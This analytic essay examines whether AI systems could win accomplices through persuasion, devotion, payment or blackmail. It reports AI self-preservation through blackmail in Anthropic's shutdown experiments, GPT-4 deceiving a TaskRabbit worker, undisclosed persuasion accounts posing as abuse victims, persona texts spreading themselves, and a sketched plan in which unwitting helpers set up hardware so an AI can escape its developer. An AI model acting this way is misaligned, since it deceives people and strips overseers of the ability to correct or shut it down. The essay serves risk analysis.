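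The number of people who agree to talk matters even more for a campaign that needs many votes. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. With an effect of 5 points on each of those 73, the average effect is 0.044 points per person who saw the ad. The YouTube ad was assumed to have an effect of 0.05 points per viewer, so the low response rate cancelled the chatbot's hundredfold advantage among people who talked to it.

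Scaling up has limits too. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would gain 5,500 supporters. Showing the Meta ad to half of all American adults would gain perhaps 57,000, if people kept responding at the same rate. A campaign can simply buy a month of ordinary YouTube ads, which could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters.

These estimates are somewhat old. The chatbots wrote a median of fewer than 300 words and followed advice from canvassing research about listening and building rapport. Later experiments found that filling conversations with facts works better. A current model with better instructions would probably have a larger effect. But doubling the effect only halves the cost, and getting twice as many people to talk to a chatbot might be much harder than building a better model. The calculation also counts a changed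 opinion on tuition fees as a vote, but most people don't choose a candidate on that issue alone.

### Changing minds about candidates

Conversation can also shift voters' preferences between candidates. Lin, Rand and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature* study. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, months before the 2024 election, the AI tried to win Harris supporters over to Trump and Trump supporters over to Harris.

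David Rand says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that conversations of about six minutes with an AI meaningfully changed people's minds about whom to vote for. He says the effects were "maybe three to four times bigger" than those of a standard political ad. As in the British experiments on policy, the AI persuaded people mostly by using relevant facts and evidence.

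This is impressive, because people usually have firmer views about presidential candidates than about road charges. But ads have very little effect, so even four times their effect is small. A 2018 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Rand is also describing people who had the whole conversation, and a campaign would first have to find people willing to have one.

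### Reddit, phishing and fraud

In the best-known test of AI persuasion on people who hadn't signed up for an experiment, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the quality of GPT-4o's arguments on similar topics, it ranked at only about the 78th percentile.

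The researchers did not ask the forum's users for consent. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Reddit threatened legal action after the experiment became public, and the university said the researchers would not publish their findings. The results therefore come from a preliminary abstract that never went through peer review.

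Linch thinks the dishonesty makes the experiment more relevant, since an AI trying to gain power would presumably lie too. That is a fair point, but the lying also makes the result harder to interpret. A false story about surviving abuse may persuade people because they trust someone with that experience, so the AI's ranking doesn't measure how good its arguments were. The ranking also compares the AI with the forum's human commenters, most of whom probably change few minds, so the AI could rank very high and still fail most of the time. And because people on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, the AI already had an attentive audience.

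Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into opening a link or giving up a password. Getting a message read is easier in phishing than in politics because people have to read their email. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, an AI researched its targets online and wrote each a personal message. 54% clicked the link, the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. Clicking a link is a smaller step than handing over money, so the experiment measured only the beginning of a fraud.

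Some frauds using AI have succeeded. In 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. The criminals planned the fraud and used AI as a disguise, and the employee obeyed because he thought the instructions came from his own company. The case is good evidence that AI can help people steal, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI could have persuaded him to pay without impersonating anyone.

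Fraud also needs a much lower success rate than politics. If 1 in 1,000 people falls for a scam that costs a few cents per attempt, the scammer makes a large profit, while a campaign that persuades 1 voter in 1,000 will almost never change an election's result. The lack of visible effects on elections is therefore weaker evidence against AI fraud than against AI propaganda.

### Will people listen?

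Tadepalli thinks AI persuasion is rarely visible because AI systems can win a debate but can't make anyone listen. Simon agrees that getting attention is harder than making a persuasive argument, but he sees attention as one of several obstacles and thinks changing a view someone already holds is harder still. If attention is the main obstacle, AI should do well where people are already listening and badly where it has to interrupt them. The evidence so far mostly fits this prediction. Fewer than 2% of people answered the campaign's texts, and only a little over 1% of those who saw the paid invitation on Meta wrote anything to the chatbot. But the AI did very well among Reddit users who had asked for an argument.

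This obstacle may be shrinking, though. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). One voter NPR interviewed, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT, which is far more attention than any campaign could have bought from him. At least 38% of voters have also got election information from AI-written summaries in search engines, according to a consultants' trade body cited in Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*.

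Campaigns are trying to reach these voters by influencing the sources chatbots use. A candidate for a transit board near Denver found that chatbots didn't recognise his race as real, so he got himself and his opponents listed on the election website Ballotpedia. Hindustan Times reports that a cybersecurity firm found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites posing as local newspapers, designed to trick chatbots into giving certain candidates favourable coverage.

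Campaigns, scammers and others who don't already have an audience struggle to get people's attention. A company that runs a popular chatbot has much less trouble, as would an AI that has its own aims and is already someone's assistant. Their influence also might not appear as a swing to one party. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, which would make people more confident without changing how they vote.

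### Is it just too early?

Campaigns may also have been slow to adopt AI, in which case effects should appear once they have learned to use the tools. But they have adopted some uses of AI very quickly. Spending on AI-generated ads appears to have grown more than 3,000-fold since 2024, to $187 million, and in a survey of American political consultants, 83% said they regularly use AI in their work.

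However, much of that work is sorting data and drafting messages. Campaigns still rarely use AI for conversation, which is what it does best in experiments. Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan paid $170,000, less than a thousandth of what campaigns spent on AI ads, to a company whose AI chats with voters by text. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting business expect such chats to be revolutionary, while others consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. Slow adoption can explain why few people have had these conversations, but not why most voters ignored the chatbots that did contact them.

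### Do the effects fade too fast?

In some experiments, including the British ones and the tuition study, the effects of AI persuasion appeared soon after contact and were gone a few months later. If fading were the main reason so little is visible elsewhere, we should still see effects soon after contact. Brief effects can also be enough, since a campaign can send its messages in the last week before an election and a fraud may need to work for only an afternoon. The effects of human persuaders fade too, so fading explains why campaigning in general achieves little, but not why AI hasn't outdone humans. Some effects also last longer. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and according to Linch the reduction was still there two months later.

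### Would anyone notice success?

The most successful manipulation may go undetected. The Reddit accounts argued with people for months without revealing that researchers ran them, and the analysts in the farming study never suspected that their agent had assigned preferences. Companies have less reason than academics to reveal what they are doing. A shop whose chatbot sells more would probably keep the method secret, and outsiders would see only the higher sales.

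Large covert successes should still leave traces. Some operations would come to light through leaks, court cases or the companies whose models they used, and a few of those should turn out to have worked. Sales or election results should also change in ways that ordinary causes can't explain. The reports Tadepalli cites describe many exposed operations but no impressive ones. This makes it unlikely that AI has secretly been moving millions of votes, but it doesn't rule out thousands of small successes, which wouldn't be noticeable in total sales or votes.

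### Are the experiments testing the wrong skill?

Changing someone's rating on a questionnaire may have little to do with getting them to vote, quit a job or break a rule, so an AI that persuades people in experiments might achieve little outside them, even with everybody's attention. In the petition and donation experiments discussed earlier, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of effect can be uncorrelated, which supports this explanation. If it is the main reason for the gap, a model that gets better at arguing about policy will not necessarily get better at moving people to act, even when they listen to it for hours.

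Tadepalli suspects that the participants were also unusually easy to persuade, because people who agree to discuss an issue with a chatbot may not feel strongly about it. The AI's larger lead over humans among people who disagreed at the start is some evidence against this. But someone can disagree with a policy without caring much about it, and few people in these experiments had anything to lose by changing their minds, whereas a voter who switches parties may have to explain it to their family.

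To distinguish this explanation from the lack of attention, researchers would need to run an experiment on people who are already talking to a chatbot for their own reasons, then follow what those people do. Most field tests so far have used advertisements, which viewers can ignore. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three language models write personalised ads and ran them on Meta's platforms. They describe the effectiveness of AI persuasion in real-world settings as "largely underexplored".

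## Would people serve an AI out of devotion or for pay?

An AI might need only three or four people to get a computer delivered and plugged in. That is far fewer than the millions it would have to reach to change the result of an election, most of whom ignore messages from strangers. Some people might help out of devotion to the AI, and others for pay. Threats are a third possibility, but they work differently. Research on cults is the best evidence on how strangers become devoted followers.

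### How groups win followers

In 1962 and 1963, the sociologists Lofland and Stark observed a small religious group on the American West Coast that was the beginning of the Unification Church in America, whose members later became known as Moonies. The group expected God to restore the world to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) lists seven conditions for conversion. All 15 converts on whom the sociologists had complete information met all seven.

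| Condition | Example from the group |
| --- | --- |
| Lasting, strongly felt tension | A factory worker saw himself as a scholar and inventor but had failed at college twice |
| A religious way of understanding problems | Converts knew little about psychiatric or political explanations |
| Active searching | Converts had gone from church to church, or tried occult groups |
| A turning point in life | A business had just failed, or a course of study had ended |
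| An emotional bond with a member | A graduate student grew attached to the missionary while still doubting the doctrine |
| Few close ties outside the group | One student who believed the message gave up the group for his new wife |
| Intensive daily contact with members | Neighbours who had professed belief for months committed themselves only after the missionary moved in with two of them |

The first six conditions produce what Lofland and Stark call a "verbal convert", who sincerely professes the belief but does nothing for the group. The seventh turns this person into a "deployable agent", who gives the group their time, money and labour. An AI looking for accomplices would need deployable agents.

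Arguments played a fairly small role in conversion. People usually became friends with members while they still found the doctrine strange. The missionary said that when she converted in Korea, she could not agree with the message intellectually, but she enjoyed the company and stayed. In Lofland and Stark's words, "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". If that is right, a cult leader does not rely mainly on the skill in argument that was used to beat champion debaters.

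The study covered one tiny group, and Lofland later revised the model dramatically, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. McKinnon notes in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that converts describe their past in the light of their new belief, and that a good conversion story needs a troubled beginning. The tension and searching may therefore partly reflect how converts tell their stories. This is less of a worry for the bonds and daily contact, because the researchers saw some of these directly.

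A 1980 study supports the importance of outside ties. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested people who attended a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late, but they accepted the church's beliefs no more strongly and felt no closer to the group.

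The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops near London in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that many people at the time believed the church brainwashed its recruits, and that some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children. She found that 90% of the attendees did not join, and that most of those who did had left within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) reported that 4% of attendees were full-time members two years later.

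These people had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group. Of everyone who visited a centre at least once, fewer than one in 200 were still members two years later, according to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*.

These numbers are strong evidence against mind control, but a recruiter would not consider them small. Of 1,000 people at a workshop, about 40 were still working full-time for the church two years later. The church asked them to give up their careers and marry partners it chose, much more than an AI would need to ask of most accomplices.

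### What Aum Shinrikyo's followers could and couldn't do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, shows what devoted followers can achieve when some are trained scientists. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties and millions of dollars, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The man in charge of its biological weapons had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology. Another senior member was a doctor.

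In March 1995 the group released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, and that an earlier attack in the town of Matsumoto killed seven.

Most of the group's other plans failed. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, despite years of work. Bleek blames careless methods and a lack of practical knowledge gained from working with living organisms. Members also bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and searched Nikola Tesla's archive for a machine that could cause earthquakes. In 1990 the group spent millions on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Shoko Asahara, its leader, seems to have chosen projects largely on a whim, and nobody stopped him.

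An AI might direct a group like Aum Shinrikyo more sensibly than its leader, Shoko Asahara, did. It could tell followers that an earthquake machine was a fantasy and answer technical questions at any hour. But the group also lacked manual skill, which is hard to teach in words, and better direction would not have won it the 1990 parliamentary election.

The group needed very few people who knew what they were taking part in, which matters for any plan that depends on accomplices. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks and murders. Ordinary members helped by staffing production sites, and Bleek thinks they often didn't know what the sites were for.

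The second is how gradually the inner circle became violent. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and members secretly burned the body. A few months later they killed one of his friends, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone involved to go to the police. Asahara needed years of living close to these people to bring them to this level of violence.

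The plot wasn't discovered early, even though it had so many participants. Neighbours complained to police about a foul smell from one of the group's buildings. The police took samples but didn't test them until after the attack on the underground.

### How a chatbot compares with a cult leader

A chatbot would have several advantages over Asahara, and the most important is probably availability. Lofland and Stark's seventh condition requires daily and even hourly access to believers. Human groups achieve this by moving recruits into shared houses, but a chatbot is available at any hour without anyone having to move. It can also be present at a turning point in someone's life, because people already tell chatbots when they lose a job or a partner, while a missionary would have to happen to meet them that month.

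Patience and memory matter too. The group's members spent 11 months persuading one woman to leave her flat and live with them. A chatbot can spend that long on someone at almost no cost, and recall every doubt the person has mentioned. But memory may help less than expected. In the five-day experiment described above, a chatbot's memory of past conversations did not make people feel closer to it.

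The largest difference between the missionary and a popular chatbot is how many people each can reach. She gained five committed converts in her first two years, while the chatbot talks with millions of people at once. It also doesn't need lieutenants, who might misunderstand its instructions or start a rival group. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that "a god that actually responds to prayers is a far, far easier sell".

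But a chatbot can't do much of what holds people in a cult. It has no body, so it can't share a house or a meal with anyone. When one of the early converts began to doubt, other believers in the room could persuade them to stay, whereas someone who begins to doubt a chatbot can close the chat and go to their family. Lofland and Stark took intensive contact to mean physical closeness, although they wrote in 1965, when the alternative was a letter or a phone call.

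A chatbot also has no social standing to share. A convert to a human leader's movement gains friends, a role and the respect of other members, whereas a person who announces their devotion to a chatbot will probably lose some respect. And the company that runs the chatbot can replace it overnight, a risk with no real equivalent for a human leader.

An AI could get around some of this by bringing people together. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI that several talented people become attached to and that helps them trust each other and work together. The AI wouldn't need to be a mastermind, and its followers would provide each other with friendship and a shared life. This seems more plausible than a cult of isolated users, but no one has tested it.

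### Attachment and delusion

Several people have acted on beliefs they formed or strengthened in long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* described the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and it reassured him. It urged him to warn the authorities, and he wrote to several security agencies. He stopped believing it after Google's Gemini chatbot told him the discovery was almost certainly not real.

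In a more dangerous British case in 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika chatbot, which he considered his girlfriend, that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. That Christmas he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. The chatbot had encouraged the plan, but he had come up with it himself.

Individual cases like these don't show how often this happens. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

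The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service of this size would have many users with psychosis even if it never affected anyone's mental health. The first figure therefore does not mean that ChatGPT made half a million people psychotic. Researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use a chatbot to find out how many cases it causes or worsens. The attachment figure is more informative about potential accomplices, but OpenAI based it on what people wrote to the chatbot, so it doesn't measure what they would do for it.

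Some users have acted on their attachment to an AI. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, users campaigned to get the old model back under the slogan "Keep4o". Many said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The campaign to save GPT-4o is the clearest case so far of people acting together to keep an AI system running, and it worked for about six months. But there is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised it. People also campaign to save television series, so the campaign alone does not show that the model wanted to survive.

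### Users who spread a persona's texts

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay by Adele Lopez, describes behavior that looks more like service to an AI. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners said they had "awakened" a personality in their chatbot, most often GPT-4o. Such a persona typically had a name, described the user as its partner, and talked about spirals, recursion and its own consciousness.

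In the typical case, the user first posts an introduction on the persona's behalf. They stop posting about their earlier interests, and after some weeks the chatbot writes nearly everything they post. They then begin a project. They may publish "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files that preserve one persona so it can be recreated later. Others set up forums, campaign for AI rights, or publish manifestos that they hope will end up in the training data of future models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, about half worked.

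CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that about 30% of cases led to a project. That is a high rate considering the effort involved, but it applies only to people who posted publicly about their persona, since a search of Reddit would miss anyone who had the same conversations and told nobody. There is no estimate of how many users had such a persona, and Lopez's account comes from informal reading, without a systematic count or a comparison group.

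Lopez calls most of these relationships parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs, though she considers some benign. She points out that a parasite doesn't need intentions, and these personas might not have any either. If some personas produce text that includes a request to copy it, and some readers do, those personas will become more common whether or not any system has a goal. But Lopez believes the personas genuinely care about the spiral, because they discuss it so much among themselves. That is weak evidence, since chatbots that receive each other's mystical texts will probably reply in the same style.

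A commenter on the essay offers a simpler explanation. The users may believe they are helping sentient beings in a precarious position, which would make their behavior "misguided altruism". Both explanations could be true, because good intentions could be what leads people to spread the text.

Other writers describe the episode with more confidence than the evidence supports. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* says that GPT-4o created a mystical religion "to propagate itself through human hosts", but nobody has shown that GPT-4o had this purpose. *Persona Parasitology* is more useful because it draws testable predictions from the comparison with parasites. For instance, if selection for copying drives the spread, the most common personas should be the ones whose seeds work best, even when their users are worse off.

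Some behaviour in these cases resembles the pursuit of a goal. Lopez reports that the chatbot was often the first to suggest moving a persona to another company's model. To show that a system was pursuing its own survival, researchers would have to find it doing so in varied situations, including with users who had no interest in awakened AIs, and changing its approach when the first one failed. Lopez's collection contains no such evidence, but it does show that some people will spend months posting an AI's words and recruiting others, even if the AI has no plan.

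### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The best measurements come from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could give users false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that should depend on their own values.

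| Finding | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |

The second and third rows matter most here because they count people who seem to have been affected. Some had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, users called the AI "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of that may be role-play.

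Rates this low are hard to measure. In a validation test, the rating model was within one step of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four steps. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, errors would account for most of the 0.076%. The true rates could also be higher. People who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so. And the researchers excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so they would have missed some of the people most willing to help an AI do harm.

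Claude most often distorted people's beliefs by agreeing with them. When someone suspected that their colleagues were spying on them, it would write "CONFIRMED", and the user would come back with a larger theory. Users usually sought out this agreement and built on it, so Claude did influence them, but in a direction they chose. An AI trying to recruit accomplices would have to persuade people to do things they weren't already inclined to do, and Sharma and colleagues' results provide little evidence of how many would agree.

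Researchers found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Training on such ratings, as OpenAI did for the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, could therefore make these conversations more common.

### Hiring people

Paying people is simpler than winning their devotion. A courier doesn't need to love her customers or share their beliefs, and she reads their messages because that is her job. An AI that paid people would therefore avoid most of the trouble campaigns have in getting attention.

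The best-known example is from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. A team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4, which had been told to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should not reveal that it was one. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

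A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, so it acted less independently than retellings often suggest. Current agents can use websites themselves, and some services are now built for them. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents find people by skill and location and book them for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or attending a meeting.

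So far there seems to be little demand. Many more people offered their services on RentAHuman than agents had work for. When Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, signed up that month, he mostly found jobs promoting AI start-ups. People had presumably given the agents these tasks, so the site isn't evidence of what an AI would do with aims of its own. But it suggests that GPT-4's lie may have been unnecessary, since plenty of people will knowingly work for an AI.

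An AI also doesn't need a special service to hire people, since anyone with an email address and a way to pay can hire a courier, an electrician or a lawyer who has never met them. It does need money and accounts that pass identity checks, which usually means finding a company or a person willing to lend their name. Pay also gives the AI only weak control over people. A hired worker will probably refuse a job that looks illegal, and has little reason to keep quiet if the police ask about it. Devoted followers might do such a job, or keep quiet about it, without being paid, but they are much rarer.

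### Helpers who don't know what they are doing

A worker can't refuse to take part in a crime they don't recognise. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were filming a prank show. In the weeks before, men they took for producers had paid them to play similar pranks on strangers. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both women.

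The men deceived them about the whole purpose of the task, but it is often enough to show each person only a small part of a plan. Suppose an AI wants to run a copy of itself on computers that its developer doesn't control. It pays an agency to register a company, and a letting agent finds the company a small unit. An electrician fits extra sockets, a supplier delivers the machines, and a technician plugs them in and connects them to the internet. Nobody has to lie to these people about their own jobs, which are all legal and ordinary, but only the AI knows the purpose the jobs serve together.

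Human criminals use this method too, such as when they hire people to receive parcels at home and forward them. Somebody has to plan the parts, write the instructions and deal with whatever goes wrong. An AI could do that for a hundred helpers at once, which would be a bigger advantage over a human organiser than any unusual skill in persuasion.

However, dividing a plan among more people creates more chances for someone to notice something wrong. If each helper has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious enough to report it, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With fifty helpers it is about 64%. Splitting the work helps only if each person's chance of reporting falls faster than the number of people grows. It should work well for the computers in a rented unit, because businesses order such things every day, and less well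 for anything unusual.

A report also has to reach someone who takes it seriously, and for a long time reports about Aum Shinrikyo didn't. Once investigators start looking, they can follow payments and messages from one helper to the next.

### A vulnerable few, or the first of many?

How far an AI could rely on devotion depends partly on whom these chatbots have affected so far. One view is that they are an unusual minority already close to a crisis. Lopez found that the strongest predictors of being affected were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. If this view is right, the number of people affected should stay small, and few of them will have access to a laboratory or a data centre.

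By contrast, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that smarter models will win over more ordinary people, though it acknowledges that the people affected now are probably more mentally ill than average.

History gives some support to this second view. *Religious Movements*, Barker's (1986) review of the research, found little evidence for the same claim about converts to new religions, that they must be abnormally weak or pathetic. The review drew on psychologists' tests comparing converts with the normal population. Many people also go through the kinds of turning point that Lofland and Stark describe, so whether someone joins may depend partly on when they meet the group.

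The timing of the persona cases also suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the model. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise around the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o. The users can't have changed much in those few weeks, so the change in the model probably caused the rise. A different model might affect many more people, or different people. But a company could also end such an episode with another update, and it would have a strong reason to do so to avoid bad publicity. A developer couldn't update an AI that had escaped its control, but the AI would also lose access to the developer's hundreds of millions of users unless it found another way to reach them.

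Neither side has good evidence about people who are currently unaffected. In Sharma and colleagues' feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. We would expect this if the second view were right. But the data include only conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of person who sends ratings may have changed over the year.

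For an AI that needs accomplices, their skills matter more than their number. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would do whatever it asked, that would be 800 people, far more than the dozen who carried out Aum Shinrikyo's attacks. But 800 randomly chosen devotees would include few virologists or data-centre technicians. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* has the impression that the people who say they love GPT-4o or Claude are mostly older and about four-fifths women, while the engineers and security experts such a plan would need seem unusually resistant. Aum Shinrikyo did attract scientists, but through years of shared life, which a chatbot can't offer. An AI that needed a technician within a week would do better to hire one than to try to win one's devotion.

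## How much could blackmail and threats add?

People may help an AI out of devotion, for pay, or because it threatens to harm them if they refuse. Blackmail is the form of coercion that best suits an AI without a body, since the AI can carry out a threat to reveal information by sending an email. An AI working as an office assistant may also come across damaging information.

### When a threat works

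Blackmail needs damaging information, a threat the victim believes, a demand that costs less than exposure, and a victim who doesn't go to the police. Suppose exposure would cost the victim E and complying would cost C. The chance of exposure is p if the victim refuses, and q if the victim complies, because the secret may come out anyway. A victim who weighs only these costs will comply if C + qE is less than pE, which is the same as

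C < (p − q) × E

Suppose a payroll manager hid a criminal conviction when he applied for his job, and would lose £40,000 if his employer found out. He thinks the chance of exposure is 60% if he refuses to pay a blackmailer and 10% if he pays. He should pay at most (0.6 − 0.1) × £40,000 = £20,000, so a demand for £5,000 will probably succeed. But if he thinks the police could reduce the chance of exposure to 20%, his limit falls to £4,000 and he should report the blackmailer.

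Repeated demands also weaken the threat. Paying doesn't destroy the information, and a blackmailer can't prove it has deleted every copy. If the manager expects five demands of £5,000, complying will cost him £25,000, more than his limit, so he should refuse the first. Each new demand is also evidence that paying doesn't make him safe. If he comes to think the chance of exposure is 40% even if he pays, his limit falls to £8,000.

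The exception is a demand to commit a crime. If the manager makes a fraudulent payment for the blackmailer, the blackmailer then has a worse secret to reveal, and E rises. Shared crimes bound Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle together in a similar way. But the first crime is hard to extract, because the manager would have to risk prison, and few people would do that to keep a job.

Real victims don't calculate like this. A panicked victim may give up far more than they would lose from exposure, and an angry one may refuse a small demand. The inequality still helps identify weak threats.

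### The executive's affair

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which AI agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known experiment, Claude managed email at a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut it down and replace it. In some versions, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, other emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind. Claude wrote to Kyle that if he went ahead with the shutdown, others would receive "detailed documentation of your extramarital activities".

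The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta resorted to blackmail in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

In a separate version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is worrying because it suggests that tests could make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to call the situation real in some runs may also have made blackmail more likely in them.

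No real person received any of these threats, so the experiments measure how often a model attempts blackmail, not how often the attempt would work. A real Kyle could have postponed the shutdown, told his wife about the affair that evening, and switched the model off the next day. He could also have cut off its email access first, which would make p small. And the threat would have given him and everyone else at the company a much better reason to shut the model down.

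### Was the test fair?

Aengus Lynch, who led the research, said he had tried hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail someone, and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model. He also said that either a conflict between the model's goals and the developer's or a threat to replace the model was enough to produce harmful behaviour. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, an online discussion that quotes him, concludes "not debunked", with the caveat that the model had no other options left.

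Critics, most famously the blogger nostalgebraist, object that the emails read like a story written to end in blackmail. A language model that recognises such a story may continue it in the expected way. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi writes that nostalgebraist also seems to think an AI would be right to use blackmail in a sufficiently extreme situation. If blackmail can be right in such a situation, a high rate of it there isn't clear evidence of bad values.

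Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, accepted that the scenario was unrealistic. The team had deliberately removed the compromises a model might otherwise choose. But he said Anthropic doesn't want Claude to blackmail people even in such a situation. Another member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers.

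The critics are right that the 96% figure can't be used to estimate how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. Hubinger's reply is also sound, because a model that reliably refused to blackmail people would have refused here too. Some informal evidence also suggests that the result didn't depend on the exact wording. One user who wrote variants of the scenario found that Claude Opus 4 deceived people and tried to avoid shutdown much more readily than the user had expected from Anthropic's talk of "extreme situations".

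### What later models do

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, has used blackmail in this test. Anthropic thinks the earlier behaviour came mostly from the first stage of training, on general text, and that later training failed to discourage it. Nearly all of the safety training in that later stage used ordinary chats, without an email account or other tools for the model to use.

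The obvious remedy, training a model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, cut its average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well. Because these conversations look so little like the tests, their success is better evidence that the training will carry over to new situations.

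A perfect score on the blackmail test is limited evidence that a model won't blackmail people in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail after training on scenarios like the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models did. Newer models may also recognise the story of Kyle, which has been widely reported. Anthropic accepts that its checks can't rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action.

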